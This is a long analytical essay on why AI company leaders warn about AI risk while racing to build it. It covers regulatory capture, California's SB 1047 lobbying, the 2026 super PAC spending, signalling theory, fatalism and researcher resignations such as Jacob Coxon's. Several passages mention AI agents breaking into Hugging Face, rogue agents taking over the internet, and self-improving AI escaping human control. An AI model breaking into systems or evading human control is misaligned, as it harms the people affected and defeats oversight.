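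Amodei's story about recruits who chose Anthropic for its practices is evidence of moral legitimacy, and he tells it openly because the race to the top depends on it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, takes a harsher view. After Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, she said that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" because it no longer served its interests, according to the AI Now Institute. Seven months later, Amodei was warning that rogue AI agents might soon take over the internet. If self-interest explains both actions, the share offering might account for the change, but Khlaaf's critics could fairly ask for a theory that predicts when looking safe will benefit a company.

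The claim about rules goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. People now call this *regulatory capture*, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never used the phrase. Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, and 40 per cent for a start-up with $50 million. The larger company might lobby for the law even if it thought the danger was imaginary.

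Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment data company PitchBook, suspects that the leading companies are using safety as a reason to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors (*Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, a shorter version of the AP article). On the day Amodei's September essay came out, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of making a case to "stop open source", meaning models that anyone can download and modify, and to concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026).

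Stigler's rule has many exceptions. An essay in ProMarket, written for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article, argues that industries mostly do not acquire their regulation, and that it nearly always matters whether regulators believe a regulation will do good. A second ProMarket essay calls the words "as a rule" the article's most obvious overclaim. Even so, if regulators act on what they believe, an AI company that supplies their beliefs about AI risk can influence them without capturing them.

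Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in the AP analysis that talk of existential risk distracts from dangers that exist today, including military AI systems that are "already used to kill people". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow urgent ones.

Burke's summary of Shoker's view also lists hacking by AI agents among the neglected subjects. But according to Berkowitz, Amodei's September warnings cited a real break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said it could have been far worse. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also discusses surveillance, autonomous weapons, lost jobs and electricity prices. He treats the first two mainly as things future AI might make possible, so Shoker could reply that he still says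 too little about how armies use AI now.

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, told Popular Science that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and also reckless to ignore them. Survey experiments suggest that ordinary readers can worry about both present harms and extinction, but legislatures have limited time. The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms would need evidence that lawmakers dropped work on those harms because they were spending their time on extinction risk.

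### The MisAnthropic Statement

Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in 2023. On 18 November 2026 the center published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses his company, Anthropic, of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". The signers say the company uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and ask people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

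The organisers deliberately published a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. They singled out Anthropic, though its rivals are also racing to develop AI, because they think it is the only one that presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends.

Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers seldom agree about AI. They include Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, a former prime minister of Nepal, and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement.

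People with such different views could sign because the text leaves open how dangerous AI is. Someone who wants a pause can sign believing that Anthropic's warnings are true and that the company ignores them, while an accelerationist can sign believing that the warnings are exaggerated and that Anthropic profits from them. The breadth of the list therefore supports the charge of inconsistency, but it isn't evidence for or against the warnings. Some signers also have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, now runs another AI company.

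Constantin reports three more specific charges from the Center's announcement. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage. This is the most direct evidence that a danger can also be a selling point, although a company can hardly sell shares without describing its strengths. The second concerns the pause promise that Anthropic weakened in February. The third is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, which readers can check against the record.

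### What the companies asked lawmakers for

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models. It required developers to adopt a safety plan, largely of their own design, and to be honest about whether they followed it. It also tied a developer's legal liability for a catastrophe to the quality of its plan.

A year earlier, Altman had asked the US Congress for regulation, and many people suspected him of seeking rules that would favour OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). Yet OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that regulation should come from the federal government, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. Fortune had reported in July that Congress had mostly given up on acting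 before that year's elections, so in practice OpenAI was asking to wait, though it may have sincerely preferred federal rules to fifty sets of state rules.

Google and Meta also objected to the bill in letters to its author, state senator Scott Wiener, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Local News Matters reported that Meta told lawmakers the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". Musk, unusually among builders, supported it. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) suggested his motives might be mixed, since he had called for a six-month pause in AI development while his own AI projects continued.

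Anthropic first offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. AI Safety Newsletter's *California AI Legislation* lists the changes Anthropic wanted, which included removing a planned state regulator called the Frontier Model Division, limiting penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk, and dropping identity checks on large buyers of computing power. The legislature removed the division and narrowed the penalties but kept the checks. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain and still complained about "overly expansive whistleblower protections". The Nation (2024) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

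The simple version of the capture theory fits this case poorly. As Anthropic pointed out in its letter, the bill would have affected the large laboratories and mostly exempted smaller developers. Yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it only lukewarm support. More than 130 start-up founders also opposed it, so not all small companies felt safe from it. A better reading is that a company gives up very little by asking for regulation in general, and that such a request is weak evidence of whether it will accept a particular law.

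The Center's charge that Anthropic weakened a safety bill is accurate. Anthropic wanted the state to act mainly after harm had occurred, because it thought the science was too young for fixed rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei now asks for nearly the reverse. He wants mandatory outside testing of the largest models and a government power to block the release of unsafe ones, as in aviation. Anthropic's 2024 letter had suggested that stricter rules might make sense in two or three years, and Amodei made his request about two years later. That timing counts against the possible criticism that Anthropic came to favor strict rules only once it was big enough to afford them.

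Anthropic took a middle position by supporting transparency laws, which require companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei writes that the company helped pass California's SB 53 in 2025, and similar laws in New York and Illinois. These laws required little of Anthropic, which already published a safety policy. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

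The companies also disagreed about *preemption*, where federal law overrides state law. OpenAI and Google asked the White House for it in March 2025. When Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years, Amodei publicly opposed the ban, though he wanted a federal transparency standard.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs put $79 million of AI industry money into 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections. Super PACs are American political funds that can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna, as well as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. An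 opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Meta had set up its own super PACs in 2025 to support state politicians friendly to AI.

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in close general-election races lost too, and Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the super PACs changing tactics in response to a backlash from voters in both parties.

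So the money bought little influence, but it does show what the donors wanted more clearly than their warnings did. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave much the same warning and asked for much the same rules. During the same campaign, OpenAI's president helped fund the fight against state AI laws, while Anthropic helped fund the fight for them.

### Fears that came before the companies

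Some builders voiced these fears before they had any AI to sell. Altman did so in February 2015, and Musk gave $10 million that year to research on keeping AI beneficial. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) treats Musk's gift as a rebuttal, because he made it two years before critics first accused him of using AI risk as a tactic. But the relevant date is when he acquired a stake in AI, not when he was accused. He helped found OpenAI at the end of 2015 and later started xAI. His gift is good evidence of what he believed in 2015, but weaker evidence of why he warns about AI now.

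Warnings have also become riskier for the companies that issue them. The AP analysis reports that President Donald Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and that Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A company that depends on the government for contracts, building permits and export rules has reason to avoid such attention. Sacks's complaint suggests that warnings are not an easy way to win political favour, at least under this administration, though a company might be looking ahead to the next one. Plaintiffs have also begun to quote the warnings in court.

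A warning can be both self-interested and true. A company that sells flood insurance profits when people fear floods, but we would still measure the river to find out whether it is rising. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that popular media have given critics of existential-risk talk plenty of space, but that hardly any scholars have developed the case against it rigorously. Some of the industry's opponents also find the advertising charge inadequate. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* accepts that there is plenty of hype but argues that dismissing AI as hype, or its doomsayers as advertisers, is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening.

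### What a warning reveals about the warner

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses the same amount by making it whether or not it is sincere. A *costly signal* is an act by which a sincere party loses less than an insincere one. A three-month delay might lose two AI companies the same revenue, but the company that really fears a disaster loses less overall because it values the lower chance of disaster, so it is more likely to accept the delay.

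A warning can be much weaker evidence of sincerity than a costly delay. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 AI companies sincerely fear the technology and another 100 are opportunists. With no other information, an observer should think any given company 50 per cent likely to be sincere. If 90 of the sincere companies issue warnings, and so do 60 of the opportunists because they have noticed that warnings are good for business, then 60 per cent of the companies that warn are sincere. If 40 sincere companies accept a costly delay but only 5 opportunists do, then 89 per cent of the companies that delay are sincere.

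| What the company does | Sincere companies | Opportunists | Chance that it is sincere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issues a warning | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Stays silent | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Accepts a costly delay | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Does not delay | 60 | 95 | 39% |
| Issues a warning but does not delay | 54 | 57 | 49% |

The last row assumes that, within each group, companies that warn are no more likely to delay than those that stay silent. If a company then warns and carries on at full speed, the observer's opinion of it ends up almost unchanged. Silence looks bad, so opportunists have a good reason to warn. If they all learned this and warned as often as sincere companies do, the observer would learn nothing about a company from its warning.

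A more suspicious person, who starts out thinking that only one company in five is sincere, should raise that estimate to 27 per cent after a warning and to 67 per cent after a delay. A delay is weaker evidence if opportunists also postpone models for business reasons and claim they did so out of caution. If 30 of the 100 opportunists do this, a delay raises a starting belief of 50 per cent only to 57 per cent, less than a warning does.

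The same reasoning applies to lobbying. Amodei describes Anthropic's policy proposals, and the money it plans to put behind them, as first steps "to signal our seriousness". Spending money signals sincerity only if an opportunist would have kept it. Rolfes and Palihapitiya think an opportunist in Anthropic's position would gladly have spent it to weaken the competition. They would find it much harder to explain a campaign for a rule that cost Anthropic more than it cost its rivals.

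## Fatalism, curiosity and the choice to leave

Some builders have written as if they had little to decide, because the technology would arrive whatever anyone did. Arguments about rivalry and self-interest, by contrast, both depend on a builder deciding whether to continue.

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would receive start-up pay. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". That December they and several others founded OpenAI. The exchange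 became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it in full.

The remark about Google is the race argument. The claim about humanity is *fatalism*, the belief that people could not stop the technology even if they tried together. Someone who accepts only the race argument thinks stopping alone would be bad, so they have a strong reason to seek an agreement for everyone to stop. A fatalist expects any such agreement to fail, so they have no reason to work for one. Both keep building in much the same way, but they should respond very differently if a rival offers to slow down.

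Altman's question was also all-or-nothing. Stopping humanity from ever developing AI may be impossible, but delaying it by ten years may still be quite possible, and someone who fears the technology should care a lot about those ten years. Altman now seems to agree. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he argued for pacing and suggested that the leading companies were discussing collective action.

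### How the belief can make itself true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Fatalism about technology can work the same way.

In an invented case, a joint pause would be worth 20 to each of two companies, and a company that commits to a pause which then collapses loses 5. Committing is worthwhile if the company thinks the chance of success is above 20 per cent. If both put it at 10 per cent, each expects to lose 2.5 by committing, so neither does. The pause doesn't happen, and both conclude that they were right to be pessimistic. If both put the chance at 30 per cent, with the same technology, each expects to gain 2.5, so both commit and the pause happens.

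This can happen only if the believer has some influence over the result. If a third company would build the technology regardless, the pessimists are correct. A newspaper columnist's fatalism probably changes nothing, but Altman was able to start a laboratory and did so. OpenAI gave Google a serious competitor, some of its staff left to found Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI. Nobody can say how fast AI would have advanced without these three well-funded laboratories, but it is hard to believe they made no difference.

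Fatalism also discourages preparation. People who are sure that no agreement can hold don't spend years working out how inspectors would check a data centre. When a government becomes interested in an agreement, the inspection methods aren't ready, and the idea looks as impractical as the fatalists said.

### Valuable technologies that people left alone

Fatalism is a general claim about technology, so it can be tested against technologies other than AI. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, did this in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought. She listed technologies that people had slowed or abandoned even though they looked valuable, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Hardly any country has pursued genetic modification of people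 either, even though it might make a country more competitive, and countries reached that position without much explicit coordination.

One of Grace's examples is the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. By her estimate, the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year during that time. Evidently a regulator can hold back something very valuable for decades, and for reasons that look poor in hindsight.

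AI Impacts has since studied several cases more closely, including geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Smith and Wagner estimated in 2018 that geoengineering by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cost a little over $2 billion a year for the first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford. None had done it when AI Impacts wrote. Nuclear power is a less clear example of restraint. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders, partly because safety rules and public opposition had made reactors slow and expensive to build, and partly because demand for electricity grew less than they had expected. Only some countries held back, and France kept building until reactors supplied most of its electricity.

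An obvious objection is that none of these technologies offered rewards on the scale of AI. A country that pays for geoengineering shares the benefit with everybody else. A utility that gives up a reactor can burn gas and sell the same electricity. AI companies expect their product to do most of the work that people are now paid for, and armies want it too. Grace partly answers the objection by arguing that a technology likely to kill its owner is worth little to that owner. But this restrains only builders who believe in the danger, and one who thinks the risk is 2 per cent will still see an enormous reward.

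The objection seems right, though limited. These cases can't show that people would hold back from something as lucrative as AI, but they do refute the claim that people always build whatever is feasible and valuable. In most of them, regulators, voters or professional opinion restrained the builders, so they are better evidence that societies can stop builders than that builders will stop themselves.

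### Technically sweet problems

Some people keep building because the problem fascinates them. Writers usually cite J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an edited transcript, places his famous remark on the second day, 13 April: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." Oppenheimer added that people argue about what to do with the thing only after the technical success, as they had with the atomic bomb.

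He made this remark to explain why scientists' resistance to the hydrogen bomb had weakened once a better design appeared in 1951, though people often quote it as a confession about Hiroshima. He was describing a habit without defending it. He told the hearing that he did not think anybody had opposed making the atomic bomb, although Joseph Rotblat had left the project in 1944.

*‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) reports that Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, but that he no longer does.

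Researchers can be driven by curiosity without believing that they have rivals or that the technology is inevitable. If curiosity were their main motive, they would carry on even when no competitor was near, and would drift away once the work became routine, however urgent the race. Hinton's early career fits this quite well. He took up neural networks as a graduate student in 1972, when few researchers believed in them, and kept working on them for decades although there was no race to win.

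Curiosity is a much weaker explanation of what companies do. A researcher may train a model because the problem is beautiful, but investors don't usually spend billions of dollars on data centres for that reason. Curiosity probably better explains why companies have found so many able people willing to do the work, including people who are frightened of it.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Hinton told Metz that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Calling it an excuse suggests that he didn't entirely believe it. The excuse is a claim about one person's contribution, and it can be true even if fatalism is false. For example, a government might be able to shut down a laboratory even if every researcher in it is replaceable.

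The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. People who say this may mean that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered with a story about 100 hungry bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. A bandit who stole a whole bowl would plainly harm somebody, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit can say that he harmed nobody, yet the villagers still lose all their food. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole.

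The same phrase can also mean that the harm will happen in full because someone else will do it, and the bean example doesn't cover that case. If the substitute would do exactly the same thing, refusing makes no direct difference to the result. Someone who judges acts by their results, as Glover was inclined to, then has to base the case for refusing on side effects, such as the example it sets.

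Bernard Williams had offered a different reply in 1973. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job developing them. If George turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it. George should therefore accept if only consequences matter. Williams thought this reasoning wrongly treats a person's deepest commitments as just one more thing to weigh against what other people will do.

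In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave a reply that still judges acts by their consequences. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. This fits two AI companies that each defend their work by saying the other would build the technology anyway. But the argument requires that the victim would have been better off if everyone in the set had acted differently, so it counts against the companies only if stopping together would prevent the harm. A fatalist who believes the harm would happen even then can escape this argument too.

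Arithmetic can partly test the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. If a company can hire someone equally able, fast and careful on the day a researcher refuses, it loses nothing. Suppose instead that it takes three months to find a replacement, who then works at 80 per cent of the researcher's speed. Over two years the researcher would have done 24 months of work, and the replacement does 21 × 0.8, or 16.8, so the refusal removes 30 per cent of the contribution. If the replacement came from a rival laboratory, that laboratory now has a vacancy, and the industry as a whole recovers only when somebody new enters the field.

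The excuse that somebody else would have done the work is weaker where talent is scarce. Google paid $44 million for the company Hinton had started with two students, which suggests they were hard to replace. Other researchers were also working on neural networks, including the two who shared the Turing Award with him, so somebody else probably would have done the same work, but perhaps some years later. The excuse is weaker still for founders, because they create the job, and nobody was lined up to start OpenAI if Altman had decided against it.

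Leaders also affect what others do. If a junior engineer resigns, the team has to reassign some tasks. If a famous scientist refuses to do the work, students may reconsider the field and officials may have a reason to ask questions, even if someone else takes over.

This excuse is in some tension with the race to the top. If one careful company affects an industry's safety that much, it presumably affects the speed of AI development too. Anthropic's founders could reply that rivals would develop the same capabilities anyway, but without the same care. That reply is consistent only if Anthropic's researchers are easy to replace in making models more capable but hard to replace in making them safer.

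### Cognitive dissonance

Builders may also come to believe that a technology is inevitable because the belief makes their work easier to live with. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called *cognitive dissonance*, when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they do. They reduce the discomfort by changing whatever is easiest to change. A researcher who thinks "this could kill everyone" and "I am helping to build it" could resign, decide that the danger is small, or add a third thought, such as "it will happen anyway" or "better me than them".

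In the best-known experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had students spend an hour on very dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were fun. On a scale from −5 to +5, students paid $1 later rated the tasks at +1.35, and those paid $20 rated them at −0.05. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while people who lied for $1 had to persuade themselves that they had meant what they said. Oddly, this implies that very well-paid AI researchers should need less self-justification than poorly paid ones, since they can tell themselves they do it for the money.

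Cognitive dissonance theory is less well supported than its fame suggests. In Vaidis and colleagues (2024), 39 laboratories tested nearly 5,000 people who wrote essays against their own views. The theory predicts that people who felt free to refuse would change their minds more than people who felt they had no choice, but they did not.

Self-justification is even harder to test in public figures, because showing that it produced a belief requires knowing what the person thought before taking the job. Altman's email is unusually helpful because he called AI unstoppable in it seven months before OpenAI existed. The belief can't have begun as an excuse for running OpenAI, although he may already have wanted to build AI and found the belief convenient.

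In September 2026 Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that among AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. If he is right, the people with the most invested acknowledge the danger, although denial is one of the responses dissonance theory would lead us to expect. They might instead be relieving the discomfort with beliefs about rivals. But because the theory can explain denial, worry and resignation equally well, it doesn't explain much about any one person.

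Some insiders do describe the discomfort. Mrinank Sharma, who led safety research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. A better test would be to ask researchers, before they join a laboratory and again a year later, how inevitable they think advanced AI is, and to compare their answers with those of people who turned down the same offer.

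### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and complain, which he called *voice*. Umoh applies the distinction to AI researchers, saying that they have access and influence if they stay and freedom to speak if they leave.

When an organization's critics leave, the pressure on it to improve can weaken. Hirschman developed this idea from the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. If an AI company's most worried staff resign, the remaining workforce may likewise be calmer and less careful.

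Hirschman also saw that people cannot fully escape some problems by leaving. A parent who moves a child out of a bad state school still lives in a town with a bad school. A researcher who resigns over the risk of extinction remains just as exposed to it, so leaving makes sense mainly as a way to fight from outside or to stop contributing. Hirschman thought this could keep people in their jobs too long, each believing that things would be worse without them. He had in mind the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as official doubters and listened to them politely without having to act on what they said.

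Hinton left Google so that he could speak openly. Metz reported that he had not signed either of the open letters on AI that came out that spring because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies while he still worked at Google. He later added that Google had "acted very responsibly", according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. Hinton, who was 75, also gave his age as part of the reason for leaving, Brown reported for the MIT Sloan School of Management. He therefore had less to lose by retiring than a mid-career researcher would.

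### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a language model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. That evening he wrote in seven posts on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

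To explain why people build what they fear, he wrote that many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and said that trying to solve alignment quickly "should require extraordinary confidence that no better trajectories exist". He was optimistic that American laboratories could agree to slow down, though he thought that preventing a global race might take something as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable. His last post asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'", which is close to Altman's wording of 11 years earlier. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reprints the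 posts and quotes his interview with the Wall Street Journal, in which he said he had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts earnest. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across many tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Several people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He thought the risk from present models was low, but said that Anthropic, though trying its best, had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks, posting in a personal capacity, said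 companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Five days later, after publishing his essay on pacing, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

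Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn about 6 million. Lichtenberg warns against reading the larger number as a sign that Coxon was more credible. Public anger about data centres had already prepared an audience, and seeing a claim repeatedly tends to make people believe it more, whether or not it is true. Gizmodo noted that Coxon acknowledged he was not revealing any secrets.

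Coxon's posts are better evidence of sincerity than most warnings because of when he left Anthropic. Its staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four. An opportunist could have waited two more months and published the same posts while owning the shares, just as the company was preparing to list at a value that might approach $2 trillion. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too.

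Coxon was less well placed to judge Anthropic. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job" (Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). By Coxon's own account he had worked there for four months, and Bremmer also left out his years at OpenAI. Four months is still short, though, and Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He expected the pressure to race to force it to cut corners later, and thought there was "maybe excessive paranoia" inside the company about OpenAI and China. So he was predicting how incentives would affect Anthropic, and an outsider could have made most of that prediction.

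Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) suggests that, unless Anthropic was ignoring Coxon completely, everyone would be better off if he had stayed and helped the company from within. Hirschman's railway example gives another reason to stay, since whoever takes over Coxon's work will probably be less worried than he was.

But Coxon, as a newcomer in pretraining, had little say over the company's strategy, and his work made its models more capable. By staying, he would have kept a little influence while continuing to add to what he objected to. Hubinger, by contrast, works on making the models safer, and he could tell the public much the same as Coxon without resigning. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon resigned. He said at the time that if people build superintelligence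 without much better alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Christiano has a better reason to be inside than Coxon had, because a board member can vote on what the company does.

Hubinger and Coxon agree about the danger and the lack of a plan. They seem to disagree about whether there is a better option than racing carefully, and so about how much fatalism to accept. Hubinger's case for staying would be much easier to assess if he could point to a model that Anthropic delayed, or a training run it cancelled, because people like him objected.

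## How a warning could lead to restraint or take its place

Hubinger and others who warn from inside a company hope their warnings will eventually affect what it does. Social scientists have described several ways this could happen, and about as many ways public statements could make action less likely. None of them depends much on the company's motives. For example, a company can end up bound by a promise it made only for show. It can also warn sincerely and come to feel that its warnings justify carrying on.

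### How words could lead to restraint

A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two company heads may each be willing to slow down if the other does, yet both race because neither knows this about the other. One could privately email the other "I will slow down if you will", but couldn't be sure the email arrived. The recipient could confirm it, but then couldn't be sure the confirmation arrived. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which no number of such confirmations makes it safe to act. A statement that both sign in public solves the problem because each can see that the other has seen it.

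The 2023 extinction statement let its signers know who else was afraid, but not whether the others would slow down. A company needs to know this if it wants to be careful only when its rival is. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing each other's fears won't help. A warning can even make things worse if a company head signs it and then carries on at full speed, because observers learn that the company will race despite its fear.

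Other people can also use a warning against the person who gave it. In March 1998 the European Union opened the process of admitting ten countries from Central and Eastern Europe. In *The Community Trap*, Schimmelfennig (2001) treats this as a puzzle, because the member states that opposed enlargement had more bargaining power than those that supported it. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement*, many western leaders had wanted to offer only trade, through association agreements. But the Union's governments had long described it as a community of liberal democracies. Supporters of enlargement kept citing those values, and the reluctant governments could not refuse without seeming to disown them. Schimmelfennig calls this tactic *rhetorical action*. When it works, it produces *rhetorical entrapment*, in which leaders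 are committed to arguments that lead to an outcome they did not want.

Entrapment worked on governments that cared what the other members thought of them and whose professed values called for a specific act, opening negotiations. The extinction statement does little to entrap AI builders because it doesn't specify any conduct. Critics could much more easily hold builders to a promise to hold back a model under stated conditions.

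Stated ideals may also change an organisation from within. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue that a gap between what a company says and does about its duties to society, or corporate social responsibility (CSR), can stimulate improvement, though critics usually treat it as proof of insincerity. They think this can happen even if the company never fully lives up to its ideals, because talking about an ideal is a kind of action. Suppose an AI company announces that it tests every model thoroughly before release, when it tests some of them hastily. People who join because of the announcement expect it to be true and quote it in meetings, so a manager who wants to skip a test has to explain why. The process would begin with recruits like Coxon, who was attracted by Anthropic's reputation for safety, and it can fail when they leave.

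The difficulty with this theory is that aspirational talk and empty talk look alike without a deadline for action. *Talk and Action*, a conference paper on the same question, concentrates on how talk may become action later, and a company can always say that it is too early to expect action.

### How words could replace restraint

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt departments and policies because outsiders expect them, then keep these separate from daily work, a practice called *decoupling*. An AI company might set up a safety board to please investors, then only brief it each quarter on models already on sale. Christensen and colleagues expect this gap between policy and practice to narrow. Meyer and Rowan give a reason for it to last. It suits the organisation because the board satisfies outsiders while the engineers satisfy customers,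 and connecting their work would mean disappointing one group or the other.

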